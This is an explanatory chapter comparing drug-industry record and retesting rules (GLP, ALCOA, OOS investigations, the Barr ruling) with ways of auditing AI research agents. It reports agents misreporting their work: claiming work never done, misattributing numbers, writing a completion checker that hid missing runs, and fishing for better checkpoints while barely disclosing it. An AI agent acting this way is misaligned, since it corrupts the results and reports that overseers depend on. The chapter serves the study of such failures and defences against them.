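European regulators have drafted rules for AI in drug manufacturing that would exclude most of the models discussed here. The draft, published in July 2025 as PIC/S's *Annex 22*, covers critical uses, which directly affect patients' safety, the quality of the product or the integrity of data. (PIC/S is an association of drug inspectorates.) It would treat models as follows:

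| Type of model | Critical uses | Non-critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Static and deterministic: doesn't learn during use, and identical inputs give identical outputs | Allowed, with testing and controls | Outside the annex's scope |
| Adaptive: keeps learning during use | Should not be used | Outside the annex's scope |
| Generative, including language models | Should not be used | A qualified person must ensure that outputs are suitable |

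Under the annex, a manufacturer would have to put an approved model under change control, assess whether each change requires a new test, and justify any decision not to retest. It would also have to monitor the model's performance and check whether incoming data still resemble the test data. The annex covers manufacturing, so it would not apply to the gene-screening agent.

Pharmaceutical Online still described the document as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, after about 1,300 comments. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, give a planned publication date of early 2027. The exclusion of generative models may also change. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page on a workshop held in June and July 2026, the consultation suggested support for allowing them. EMA asked experts how a manufacturer could validate adaptive models and track changes made by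 a cloud supplier.

The requirement for identical outputs is stricter than any pharmacopoeial requirement for a chromatograph. Six injections from the same vial practically never give six identical areas, and the pharmacopoeias allow this if the scatter is small enough. Regulators could set a similar limit for language models, but six repetitions would not be enough. A chromatograph's results usually lie close to their average, whereas Cui and Alexander found that repeated AI analyses can fall into separate clusters. Six runs could easily miss a cluster that appears once in 20. As with blanks, ruling out a 5% rate of unacceptable answers would take at least 59 runs with no unacceptable answers, and the manufacturer would have to repeat them after any change that might affect the answers.

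## Good laboratory practice: tracing each reported number to its source

A record of 59 acceptable runs is worth little if the numbers in it don't come from those runs. Validation and suitability tests can't rule this out, because the regulator receives their results as reports too. In the 1970s American regulators discovered that one of the country's main toxicology laboratories had reported results it never obtained. They responded with the rules of good laboratory practice (GLP) for non-clinical safety studies, many of which use animals to test whether a drug, pesticide or other chemical is harmful.

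### The Industrial Bio-Test fraud

By common estimates, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories in Northbrook, Illinois, did more than a third of US toxicology testing. In 1976 Adrian Gross, a pathologist at the FDA, looked into its rat study of the anti-inflammatory drug naproxen and found that the report did not match the records. Investigators later found results for tests that nobody had performed. In the records, "TBD" stood for "too badly decomposed" and marked rats that had lain dead too long to be examined. In 1983 a jury convicted three former managers of fraud. By a widely cited count, audits invalidated 618 of 867 studies from the laboratory (71%).

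Better toxicological methods would not have prevented this. The reports looked normal, and outsiders had rarely compared them with the laboratory's notebooks. The FDA proposed good laboratory practice (GLP) rules in November 1976, and they took effect in June 1979 as 21 CFR Part 58. The OECD adopted its own GLP principles in 1981 and revised them in 1997. Participating countries accept each other's GLP studies, so companies don't have to repeat animal tests for every market.

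### The parts of a GLP study

Suppose the manufacturer of the 50 mg tablets wants to know whether 13 weeks of daily doses damage rats' livers. One scientist, the study director, is responsible for the whole study, including the final report. Before the first dose, the director signs a study plan, which the FDA calls a protocol, setting out the purpose, doses, measurements and records to keep. The director can change the plan later only by signing and dating an amendment that gives the reason.

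Raw data are the original records of what people did and observed. The FDA's definition includes whatever someone would need to reconstruct and evaluate the report. A technician who weighs a liver writes down the weight at once, with the date and their initials. To correct a mistake, the technician leaves the old entry readable and adds the new value, the reason, the date and their initials. When the study ends, the plan, raw data, specimens and report go into an archive that a named person is responsible for.

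The quality assurance unit consists of one or more people who take no part in the study. They keep a list of all studies at the facility, which makes it harder for a study with an unwelcome result to disappear. They inspect work in progress, report problems to management as well as to the study director, and compare the final report with the raw data. The report includes their signed statement listing the inspection dates.

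The quality assurance unit usually belongs to the same company as the people it audits. The FDA allows this, but requires the unit to be "entirely separate from and independent of" the staff who direct and conduct the study. Government inspectors provide the outside check by visiting laboratories and auditing selected studies.

Most research falls outside GLP. The FDA's rules exclude basic exploratory studies of whether a substance might be useful, so they would not cover the gene-screening agent. Even in toxicology, a June 2025 roundtable of pathologists and AI developers favoured trying agents first in non-GLP studies, with a pathologist still responsible for the report (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026, *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology*). In the workflow the paper outlines, a "QA agent" would check the draft for completeness and consistency.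 Because that agent would be part of the system that writes the report, its check would be more like an author's careful review of their own draft than a review by a quality assurance unit.

### ALCOA: five rules for records

Regulators sum up what they expect of records as ALCOA, an acronym that Stan Woollen of the FDA coined in the 1990s. The rules apply in drug manufacturing and clinical trials as well as under GLP, and they carry over to agents fairly easily:

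| Rule | In the laboratory | For a research agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attributable | The entry shows who weighed the liver, when, and from which rat | The entry shows which run, model version and settings produced the value |
| Legible | Others can read the entry, even after a correction | The result has a descriptive name and a unit |
| Contemporaneous | The technician writes during the weighing | Software logs the value during the run, not while the agent drafts the paper |
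| Original | The laboratory keeps the balance's printout | The company keeps the output file as well as the summary |
| Accurate | The entry shows what the balance showed | The file holds what the program computed |

A longer version, ALCOA+, adds that records must be complete, consistent, enduring and available. For its records to be complete, the laboratory must also keep those of failed and repeated runs.

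"Attributable" needs the most adjustment for AI agents. In a laboratory it mainly means recording who did the work, since several people may have handled the same sample. An agent may carry out hundreds of runs in a day under one name, so the record has to identify the run. Whoever is responsible for the agent's work needs that information too.

### What 135 agent-written papers left out

In *Into the Unknown*, published in October 2026, evaluators asked agents for records of this kind. Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. They specified what an acceptable follow-up had to contain. Nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and the full list of requirements. They had no time limit, and the evaluators restarted an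 agent up to five times if its work was unfinished.

A language-model judge then assessed each paper and its files on three conditions:

1. *Integrity*: the work contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims.
2. *Completeness*: the agent has delivered everything the task asked for.
3. *Sufficiency*: the results meet the scientist's own standard.

None of the 135 papers met all three. Only one was complete, and 114 failed the integrity check.

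| Agent | Papers passing the integrity check (of 15) | Average share of integrity items passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 6 | 88.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 65.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0 | 64.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 59.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 57.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 54.4% |

The scoring is strict, since one failed item fails the paper. If passing 90% of the items were enough, the top three agents would pass 13, 9 and 9 papers. The other six would still pass none, so the strict scoring doesn't explain their results.

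The judge most often found that the paper did not match its code (90 papers), that reported numbers contradicted the records (85), or that the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done (68). The required files or records were inadequate in 128 papers. The requirements included a dated plan written before the evaluation runs, a training log for each random seed, and a record of attempted work. In GLP terms, the papers lacked a study plan and raw data, although the agents' instructions had asked for both.

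One of the failures shows why GLP separates auditing from the work. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four kernel families (types of mathematical function) at two settings, but its launch program included them at only one. The agent wrote a completion checker that took its list of experiments from the launch program, so the checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete when four planned experiments had never started. A quality assurance unit would have compared the runs with the plan. The evaluators read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent had treated a limited check as proof of something broader, or accepted a result despite evidence against it.

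### A judge that graded its own model

The judge was GPT-6 Astra, the same model as the best-scoring agent. It assessed every paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three assessments were favourable. Repeating the assessments reduces random variation but would not remove any tendency of the model to favour its own style of work.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the papers with the same prompt and rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, whereas Astra passed six. It passed seven papers that Astra failed and failed one that Astra passed. Both judges found the fewest faults in the papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by those by Anthropic's agents and then those by the open-weight models, so Astra's preference for its own work is unlikely to be the main reason for OpenAI's lead. Opus 5.5 was especially lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its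 own developer, but with so few papers this could be chance.

The pass counts therefore depend heavily on the judge, and nobody has established which of the two judges is closer to an expert's verdict. The second judge also ran in different software with different access to the files, so the difference in counts may not be due entirely to the model.

### Real numbers from the wrong run

*Into the Unknown* describes many of the failures as claims of work that was never done, but Alfaqeeh and colleagues read the judge's reasons and found mostly smaller discrepancies. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, and another claimed ten random seeds where the agent had run nine. Items that compared the paper with the code failed 52% of the time, while items that checked for hard-coded results failed 1%.

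The team then traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors, which left 211 reported results:

| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the quantity described | 158 |
| The value occurs only for another run, metric or condition | 47 |
| No source found | 6 |

Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 existed in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimated the share at 81% after adjusting for how they had drawn the sample. In one case, a paper reported the baseline method's fidelity of 0.9992 as that of its own method. In another, the standard deviation of a different run appeared as the error of the proposed method.

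A laboratory would make the same mistake if it reported 98.4% for one batch of tablets using the chromatogram of another. The measurement would be real and the procedure might be valid, but the number would be for the wrong batch. Searching the instrument's records for "98.4" would not reveal the error, because the number is there. A GLP auditor traces the number back through the calculation and the chromatogram to the sample, and would notice the wrong batch there.

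Searching for the value worked just as badly on the agents' papers, accepting 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. When the files hold many results, a made-up number can easily match one by chance. Suppose an agent's files hold 5,000 results spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent makes up an error rate of 0.144. The chance that at least one real result rounds to 0.144 is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%.

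The same calculation casts some doubt on the 81%. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that 88% of values they had deliberately altered also matched something in the files, so an invented number would usually have a match too and be wrongly counted as a real number from the wrong place. For example, one paper reported that its method needed 1.57 times as many operations of a certain kind, and the matching entry was a step that took 1.57 seconds, which is probably a coincidence. Confusing a method with its baseline is a much more recognisable mistake, so misattribution clearly occurs, but its share may be lower than 81%.

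### A checker that looks for the right source

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also wrote a program that tests whether a number comes from the result the paper describes. It uses no language model and works in three steps.

1. It finds every result in the agent's files that rounds to the reported number, and ignores bulk data such as long lists of measurements.
2. It compares the words around the number in the paper (C) with the words in the result's name and file path (E):

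score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

3. It repeats the search with up to ten slightly altered values. It certifies the number only if the score is at least 0.12 and no altered value does as well.

If the paper's context has eight words, the result's name has four, and they share three, there are nine different words. The score is then 3/√72, or 0.35. In a real case, a paper reported a half-chain entropy of 0.8749 bits, and the files contained 0.87487 under the name "half_chain_entropy_bits". The score was 0.38, and the program certified the number.

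Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correct (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 97%). But it certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. Most of the uncertified numbers were also correct (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so a missing certificate is a reason to look further and not evidence of misconduct.

A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, but it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the program accepted seven. Among numbers not used to tune the methods, the model and the program both accepted 52, of which 51 were correct.

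Members of the team that wrote the program labelled the numbers, though without seeing its verdicts. All the evidence comes from one benchmark. Neither a certificate nor a successful re-run shows that the experiment was sound.

The team ran the program on 99 of the papers. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6-Sol's, but only 14% in Claude Opus 5.5's. The official judge had rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6-Sol's, but it applied only two or three traceability items to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues hypothesize that Opus 5.5 reported its main results correctly and was careless with the rest.

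### Systems built to keep records

Developers can prevent many of these errors by having software, instead of the agent, copy each result into the paper. *ScientistCrew* (2026) describes a system close to this. Its agents exchange files in a fixed format. Ordinary code recomputes the numbers and rejects any comparison marked as significant if its p-value is above 0.05. The finished paper comes with a report that links every number to its source.

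*XScientist* (Luo, 2026) applies a rule similar to GLP's rule on corrections. The system never overwrites a recorded hypothesis, result or claim. It adds each correction as a new entry linked to the old one and keeps recorded failed attempts in the history. Someone with direct access to the storage could still alter these records, so the protection depends on who has that access.

ScientistTwo, the Google system whose papers scored well with automated reviewers, puts its papers through four integrity audits: re-runs, reference checks, comparisons of method with code, and a search for broken task rules and "reward hacking", which means raising the score without solving the problem. According to Nam and colleagues, the papers passed all four. This contrasts sharply with the results in *Into the Unknown*, but the difference is hard to interpret because ScientistTwo's problems all had an existing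 result to beat, while about half of the national laboratories' problems required the agent to decide which experiment would answer the question.

The largest set of records comes from the preprint *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Maier (2026) summarises in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. The preprint appeared on 19 November 2026 with 43 authors, according to *No. 036* of a newsletter on AI in science (Torres, 2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 human laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace and produced 936 studies. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,000 per study, to the output files behind them. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

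In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents made a total of 32 public corrections to their own claims before publication. One correction followed a warning from an agent that edited a journal. The editor had read the code of three submissions and found that in each one the code did not match the claims. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Less than two minutes after the warning, another agent checked its own study, discovered that the benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

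### Who audits the auditors' own work?

The systems with better records differ from GLP mainly in who checks them:

| Work | Who checks it | Connection between the two |
|---|---|---|
| GLP study | Quality assurance unit, then government inspectors | The unit shares an employer with the study's staff but takes no part in the study |
| ScientistTwo's papers | Google's integrity audit | Two people who introduced the audit also helped to create ScientistTwo |
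| The society's studies | Other agents | Many run on the same family of models |
| *Into the Unknown*'s papers | GPT-6 Astra | The best-scoring agent is the same model |

ScientistTwo's audits come from the "chain of evidence" standard in *ScientistOne* (2026), which requires every claim to have a recorded path back to a source. Meng and Pfister (2026) introduced the audit to a wider public in *Science One Framework*, and both are among ScientistTwo's seven authors. Under GLP, they could work for the same company, but the people who built and ran the system could not also certify its results. Google could meet that requirement by giving the audit to a separate team, although there would still be no equivalent of the government inspector.

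*Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems* (2026) audits how the output of 21 systems is validated. For example, an internal automated evaluation validated the output of an earlier version of Sakana's AI Scientist. No system earned the label "mitigated" on any of the audit's three dimensions.

An internal auditor can still be useful if it doesn't rely on the work it checks. In an unattended run in October 2026, the system in *Infinity Machine* (2026) chose a mathematical record of 215 to beat. The agent that proposed the problem had searched papers but not online leaderboards. A separate auditing agent searched both and found that others had already raised the record to 223. Without this check, the system would have announced an already public solution as a discovery.

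Independence is harder to define for agents than for people, because language models share many errors. About two-thirds of the society's agents ran on Claude models, and Maier reports that they shared blind spots. The auditor should therefore check the work in a different way from the author, for instance by running code where the author relied on reading, rather than just having a separate account or prompt.

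The journal's results support this. Its text-only referees noticed the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so their objections hardly distinguished corrected drafts from broken ones.

Zohrehvand and Kapacinskaite (2026) propose a similar rule in *TRACE*. They used language models to extract 2,139 working practices from 617 papers on software engineering and security, and condensed the practices into five principles for research with AI. One is to separate producing a piece of work from accepting it. They have not yet tested whether teams that follow the principles do better research.

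### The bisphenol A dispute

The best-known criticism of GLP is that it guarantees good records but not good science. This criticism became a public dispute over bisphenol A, a chemical that can imitate the hormone oestrogen and is found in some hard plastics and food-can linings. In 2008 a draft FDA assessment found the chemical safe at the levels people consume. The draft relied mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies and gave little weight to a large academic literature, much of which reported effects at low doses.

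In *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices as a Criterion for Selecting Data* (2009), John Peterson Myers, Frederick vom Saal and more than 30 colleagues pointed out that GLP arose in response to fraud and regulates how laboratories document their work. It doesn't require a sensitive test, a suitable animal or an up-to-date method. One of the studies the agencies favoured used a strain of rat that the critics considered insensitive to oestrogen. In another, the prostates of untreated mice were much heavier than other laboratories had found, so the critics suspected that the dissections had included other tissue.

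In accuracy-study terms, their complaint was about the detection limit. A laboratory that can't detect an impurity below 1% will truthfully report "not detected" for a sample that contains 0.5%, and anyone who checks that report against a perfect archive will find that it matches.

Two replies appeared in the same journal later that year. Richard Becker and colleagues, from industry associations, answered that GLP lets regulators check a study against its raw data, which published academic papers seldom allow. Rochelle Tyl, who had led the disputed studies, defended their design. Her studies used large groups of animals, several doses and exposure through food, whereas many academic studies used few animals and one or two doses, and often injected the chemical. Her mouse study also included a group given oestrogen, and those animals responded. Myers and colleagues replied that the response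 required a high dose, so it did not show that the test could detect weak effects.

The critics are right about what GLP covers. The OECD defines it as a system covering how studies are organised and the conditions under which laboratories carry them out, so the absence of GLP can't justify ignoring a study. But Becker and colleagues also have a point, because a regulator who can't see the raw data has to trust the report, as regulators did with Industrial Bio-Test.

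Better records did not end the disagreement. US agencies later combined a large GLP study with academic studies of animals raised under the same conditions. The FDA read the main results, published in 2018, as support for its view that current uses were safe, while several of the academic scientists saw evidence of harm at the lowest dose. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority cut its tolerable daily intake 20,000-fold, largely because of an academic study of immune cells in mice. The EMA and Germany's risk-assessment institute disagreed with the authority's reasoning.

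The society of agents shows the same gap between records and conclusions. Audits reproduced every headline number they tested. But when an editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the stored data, 77 of the 156 major criticisms overturned the study's main conclusion. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% presented that result as proof of no effect. Some agents made a plot in which every point could be traced to its source, but they had plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service and described the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

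### Auditing an agent's report

An audit of the gene-screening agent could follow GLP fairly closely. The agent would write its plan before it saw the results, and software outside its control would store a dated copy. The agent could add amendments but not replace the original. The same software would log every run, so the records wouldn't depend on what the agent chose to save. The auditor would take its list of required runs from the plan, and so would have found the four missing experiments that Claude Fable 5's own checker overlooked.

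The auditor should also choose numbers at random instead of checking only the main results. The papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues ran through their program contained an average of 147 numbers each, and their held-out sample suggests that about a third of such numbers lack support. If a third of the numbers in a 147-number paper were unsupported, a random sample of eight would have a more than 95% chance of including at least one unsupported number. If only 5% were unsupported, the auditor would have to trace 51 for the same chance. A company could therefore begin with a small sample and trace more numbers in reports that pass.

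The company can test the auditor as it tests its judge, by planting flaws. It would take reports whose numbers it has already traced and swap values between runs. If the auditor caught 27 of 30 swaps, its detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 97%.

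## Out-of-specification results: when a test may be repeated

An AI agent could run an experiment 20 times and write up only the best run, and an auditor who traced every number in the report to its source might not notice. Drug laboratories face a similar temptation to repeat a test when a batch fails, because the second test might pass, so they follow rules on when an analyst may repeat a test and what happens to the first result.

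Suppose the 50 mg tablets must contain 90% to 110% of the declared amount, and the assay of a new batch gives 89.5%. Chemists call this an out-of-specification result. US regulations require the company to investigate even if it rejects the batch, because the same fault may affect other batches. FDA's non-binding guidance *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) divides the investigation into two phases.

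In the first phase, the laboratory looks for a mistake in its own work. The analyst keeps the solutions and informs a supervisor, who checks the raw data, the calculations, the instrument and the reference standards. They can also use the solutions to test specific explanations. Injecting the same solution again may reveal a temporary instrument fault, and extracting the powder for longer may show that some of the drug had not dissolved. If they find clear evidence of an error, the result of a retest replaces the original, which stays on record with an explanation. An analyst who spills some of the solution should document the spill at once and not finish the analysis just to see the result.

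If the laboratory finds no error, the company reviews how it made the batch and may retest the same sample, often with a second analyst. A written procedure sets the maximum number of retests in advance. Retests that pass don't cancel the first result. The quality unit, which releases or rejects batches, must consider every result.

The quality unit can still release the batch. In one of FDA's examples, a batch tests at 89.5%, and seven retests all fall between 98.8% and 99.1%. The investigation finds no laboratory error, the production records look normal, and the other tests on the batch agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the 89.5% result did not reflect the batch's true quality, but the company would still report that result.

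### The Barr ruling

In *United States v. Barr Laboratories, Inc.* (Wolin, 1993), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey considered how far a company may rely on retests. FDA inspectors had repeatedly criticised Barr, a drug manufacturer, and the government wanted the court to make it suspend, recall or change many of its products. Judge Wolin did not fully accept either side's view of failed results.

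The government argued that a batch fails if it has a single out-of-specification result that the company can't invalidate. One of its experts would have failed a batch for even one bad tablet in a million tested, a position Wolin called extreme. Barr wanted to be able to investigate mainly by retesting. Wolin required the company to review the original test before retesting, and to set a point at which it stops testing and judges the batch. Both Wolin and the FDA reject "testing into compliance", which means retesting a batch with a real manufacturing fault until it passes.

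The court left the number of retests to scientific judgment but, based on an inspector's testimony, suggested that three passes out of four tests, or five out of six, could not overcome a failure, while seven out of eight possibly could. A simple calculation supports this. If the batch's true content is exactly at the limit, each test passes half the time. After a first failure, three retests would all pass 12.5% of the time, five 3.1% of the time, and seven 0.8% of the time. A company that allowed itself up to seven retests and stopped at the first pass would get one 99.2% of the time.

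### Averages and outliers

A company could also try to make a failing batch pass by averaging the results. Suppose an analyst measures ten tablets separately, and nine contain 51 mg and one contains 31 mg. The average is 49 mg, or 98% of the declared 50 mg, but the patient who takes the 31 mg tablet gets only 62% of the dose. Companies therefore may not use an average to pass a test that checks for differences between tablets.

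Averages can also mislead when every test uses the same well-mixed powder. FDA compares two sets of results, each with an average of 90%, which is just within the limits:

- 89%, 90% and 91%: the retests tend to confirm that the batch is weak
- 80%, 85% and 105%: the results vary so much that the measurement itself may be unreliable

The FDA allows averaging if the written method requires it. For example, the method may define one result as the average of two or three injections of the same solution, with a limit on how much they may differ. But a laboratory can't start averaging after a failure if it didn't average in the original test.

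Similar limits apply to discarding outliers. A statistical test can show that 89.5% is far from seven results near 99%, but not why. The FDA, citing the Barr ruling, therefore doesn't let companies use such a test to invalidate a chemical assay result. For biological assays, which vary much more, the US pharmacopoeia lets analysts omit outliers, but only sparingly. In a test of individual tablets, an outlier may be an accurate measurement of a bad tablet.

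### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose a useless method has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If an agent tries 20 such methods independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Choosing the highest score has a similar effect. If 20 methods are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the highest score will on average be about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean.

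| Attempts | Chance of at least one false pass | Average lead of the best score (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.2 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.9 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 2.5 |

Readers can correct for repeated attempts only if they know how many there were. With 20 attempts, requiring p < 0.0025 for each instead of p < 0.05 brings the overall chance of a false pass back to about 5%.

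A programmer who needs one good program can fairly choose the best run, but that run's score would overstate the agent's typical performance. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's flight-delay task, the best of 20 identical runs would lead by about 0.020, roughly twice the spread between the average scores of the agent and model pairings.

### Two AI systems that chose by test score

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and Sakana's The AI Scientist v2, for four pitfalls, including this kind of selection. Both systems ran on models that are now old, so the rates below may not apply to current systems. To ensure the models had not seen the problem in training, the team invented one in which a program must learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting sequences of coloured shapes.

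Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list, however the list was ordered, in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous score on each dataset, compared with 18% when it could not.

To check whether the systems trained on test data, the team reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels, so a method that had not trained on them should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data. However, in five of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up its own, and three of these runs reported 100% accuracy. The papers did not always disclose the change.

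The test for misuse of metrics used a task with two equally suitable measures of accuracy. Neither system systematically picked the one that made its results look better, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which measure the prompt listed first. The AI Scientist v2 sometimes replaced both with measures of its own.

*Selecting after seeing test results.* In machine learning, researchers use validation data to choose among methods and should use test data only once, for the final measurement. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects, each with five candidate experiments whose training, validation and test scores all gave the same ranking. They then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. A system that ignored test scores would have kept choosing the same candidates. Each figure below comes from 200 trials:

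| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems therefore used test scores to choose what to report, and The AI Scientist v2 did so more strongly. The experiment doesn't show how much this inflated the scores in their finished papers, because in real projects the candidate with the best test score often also has the best validation score.

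### Why the logs exposed what the papers did not

Luo and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for the four pitfalls in 200 projects per pitfall, half of them flawed. With only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. With the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time. For one pitfall, selection after seeing test results, adding the logs and code raised the share of flawed projects it caught from 32% to 67%, while the false alarm rate hardly changed (25% and 27%).

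The paper describes the chosen experiment, and the discarded ones often appear only in the logs. A reviewer could read an accurate account of the chosen experiment and have no way of knowing that four others were discarded.

The 74% is not good enough for an automatic verdict. Even with full access, the auditor wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one paper in ten had a particular flaw, about 22% of the papers flagged for it would actually have it. The team also planted some of the flaws by hand, along with matching log entries, and these may be easier to find than natural ones. A current model might do better.

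### InnovationEval: fishing for better runs

Newer agents have also reported selected results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes early results from InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had to invent a new way to train a language model further, with 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

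When their ideas brought little progress, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, which let random variation make a useless method look better. They then submitted the best result for each dataset, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues. The transcripts show that both agents recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model in training). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's report did not mention them.

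Taking the best result for each dataset inflates the average more than taking the best whole run. Suppose there are four datasets, and each score varies independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. Chance errors partly cancel when a run's scores are averaged, so the best of 20 whole runs would have an average about 0.9 points too high. Taking the best of the 20 scores for each dataset would make the average about 1.9 points too high, and no single run would have achieved that average.

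Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous assessment, but only 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that was within the task's scope. The difference between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of selection alone. Owen and Bye also can't tell how far the agents were deliberately cheating, confused or incoherent. The evidence comes from one research problem, but it shows that agents may select results even when they recognise the bias.

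### A rule for repeated runs

The gene-screening company's target profile requires two runs on the same data to share at least 15 of 20 genes. Suppose the first two lists share only 12. If an unsuitable agent has a 20% chance of passing with each new pair of runs, a company that kept trying would get a pass within five pairs 67% of the time. The FDA's approach suggests a rule in four parts:

1. *Log every run.* The same independent log that an audit relies on has to include runs that crash or that the agent stops early.
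2. *Fix the number of attempts.* Before the first run that counts, the plan states how many runs there will be, how the company will combine them and what counts as a pass. If the agent needs more, someone else has to approve the extra runs before they start.
3. *Give a reason for each exclusion.* The company may exclude a run only for a documented event that could have spoiled it, such as loading the wrong file. A low score is not a reason.
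4. *Report the full set.* The report lists every result, including excluded ones, and gives the average and spread of the valid runs instead of the best score.

Exclusions can still bias the result if the company looks for errors only in disappointing runs, as with the answer keys of the physics benchmarks. It should check the successful runs the same way, preferably before anyone sees the scores.

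A written instruction would probably not be enough, because both agents in InnovationEval knew what their reruns would do. The company could also keep the final test data on a server that the agent can't read and accept only the planned number of submissions. This would prevent the selection that Luo and colleagues found, because the system would have no test scores to choose by. A log alone would reveal such selection only afterwards, and only if someone read it.

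### Exploratory and confirmatory runs

A scientist might object that such rules would stifle discovery. Nobody knows in advance how many attempts a new idea will take, and an agent's main advantage may be that it can make hundreds with little effort.

Drug laboratories have a similar need when they want to find out why a batch failed. Once the company has rejected the batch, FDA sets no limit on further testing for this purpose, but no result can get the batch released.

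The same distinction works for research agents. In exploratory runs, the agent may try anything and stop at any point, but it can't use the results as proof of a finding. It then chooses one claim and tests it in confirmatory runs, with a fixed plan and data that played no part in the choice. If the agent explores 20 useless methods and takes the best one to a fresh test, that method has a 5% chance of passing instead of 64%. The limit has to cover the confirmatory tests too, because an agent that ran confirmatory tests on 20 useless methods would again have a 64% chance of seeing at least one pass.

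If the company has data from 500 people per group and saves half for confirmation, the uncertainty of each estimate rises by about 41%, so the agent will miss some real effects. For the gene-screening agent, the laboratory tests already provide fresh data. When new data are impossible to get, as with a single historical event, the agent can still report a finding if it labels the finding exploratory and states how many analyses it tried. A multiverse analysis would then show how much the finding depends on the analysis chosen.

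In InnovationEval, the agents could have explored freely for most of their 3,000 hours, then trained the final method and the baseline five times each with new random seeds and reported all ten results. The baseline needs as many runs as the new method, because the best of five runs will usually beat a single run even if the methods are identical.

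## Where the comparison with chemistry fails

When the tablet assay finds 98.4% in a new batch, nobody knows what the batch really contains. The laboratory trusts the number because the same procedure recovered known amounts of drug in a study some months earlier. The step from that study to today's batch depends on five premises:

1. The laboratory still follows the procedure it validated.
2. The quantity sought has a definition fixed in advance, and there are samples whose value somebody already knows.
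3. Today's sample resembles the samples in the study.
4. What the laboratory tests does not adapt to the test.
5. A named person answers for the result.

The person responsible for a measurement has a reason to check that the other premises still hold, even though being responsible doesn't make the number right. Trusting an agent's findings based on a validation study also requires all five premises.

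### A procedure that stays the same

In chemistry, a procedure changes mostly when the laboratory decides to change it. Analysts may follow the same few pages of steps for years.

An agent works out new steps for each question instead of following such a list, so a company can hold only the model version, the scaffold and the instructions fixed. Burugupalli and colleagues point out that traditional validation of computer systems relies on predefined scripts, whereas an agent needs testing across many plausible paths.

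Companies also have a strong reason to replace the model. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that METR's 50% time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. During a study of T months, horizons would therefore grow by a factor of 2^(T/3.6):

| Length of the study | Growth in horizons meanwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 10-fold |
| 18 months | 32-fold |

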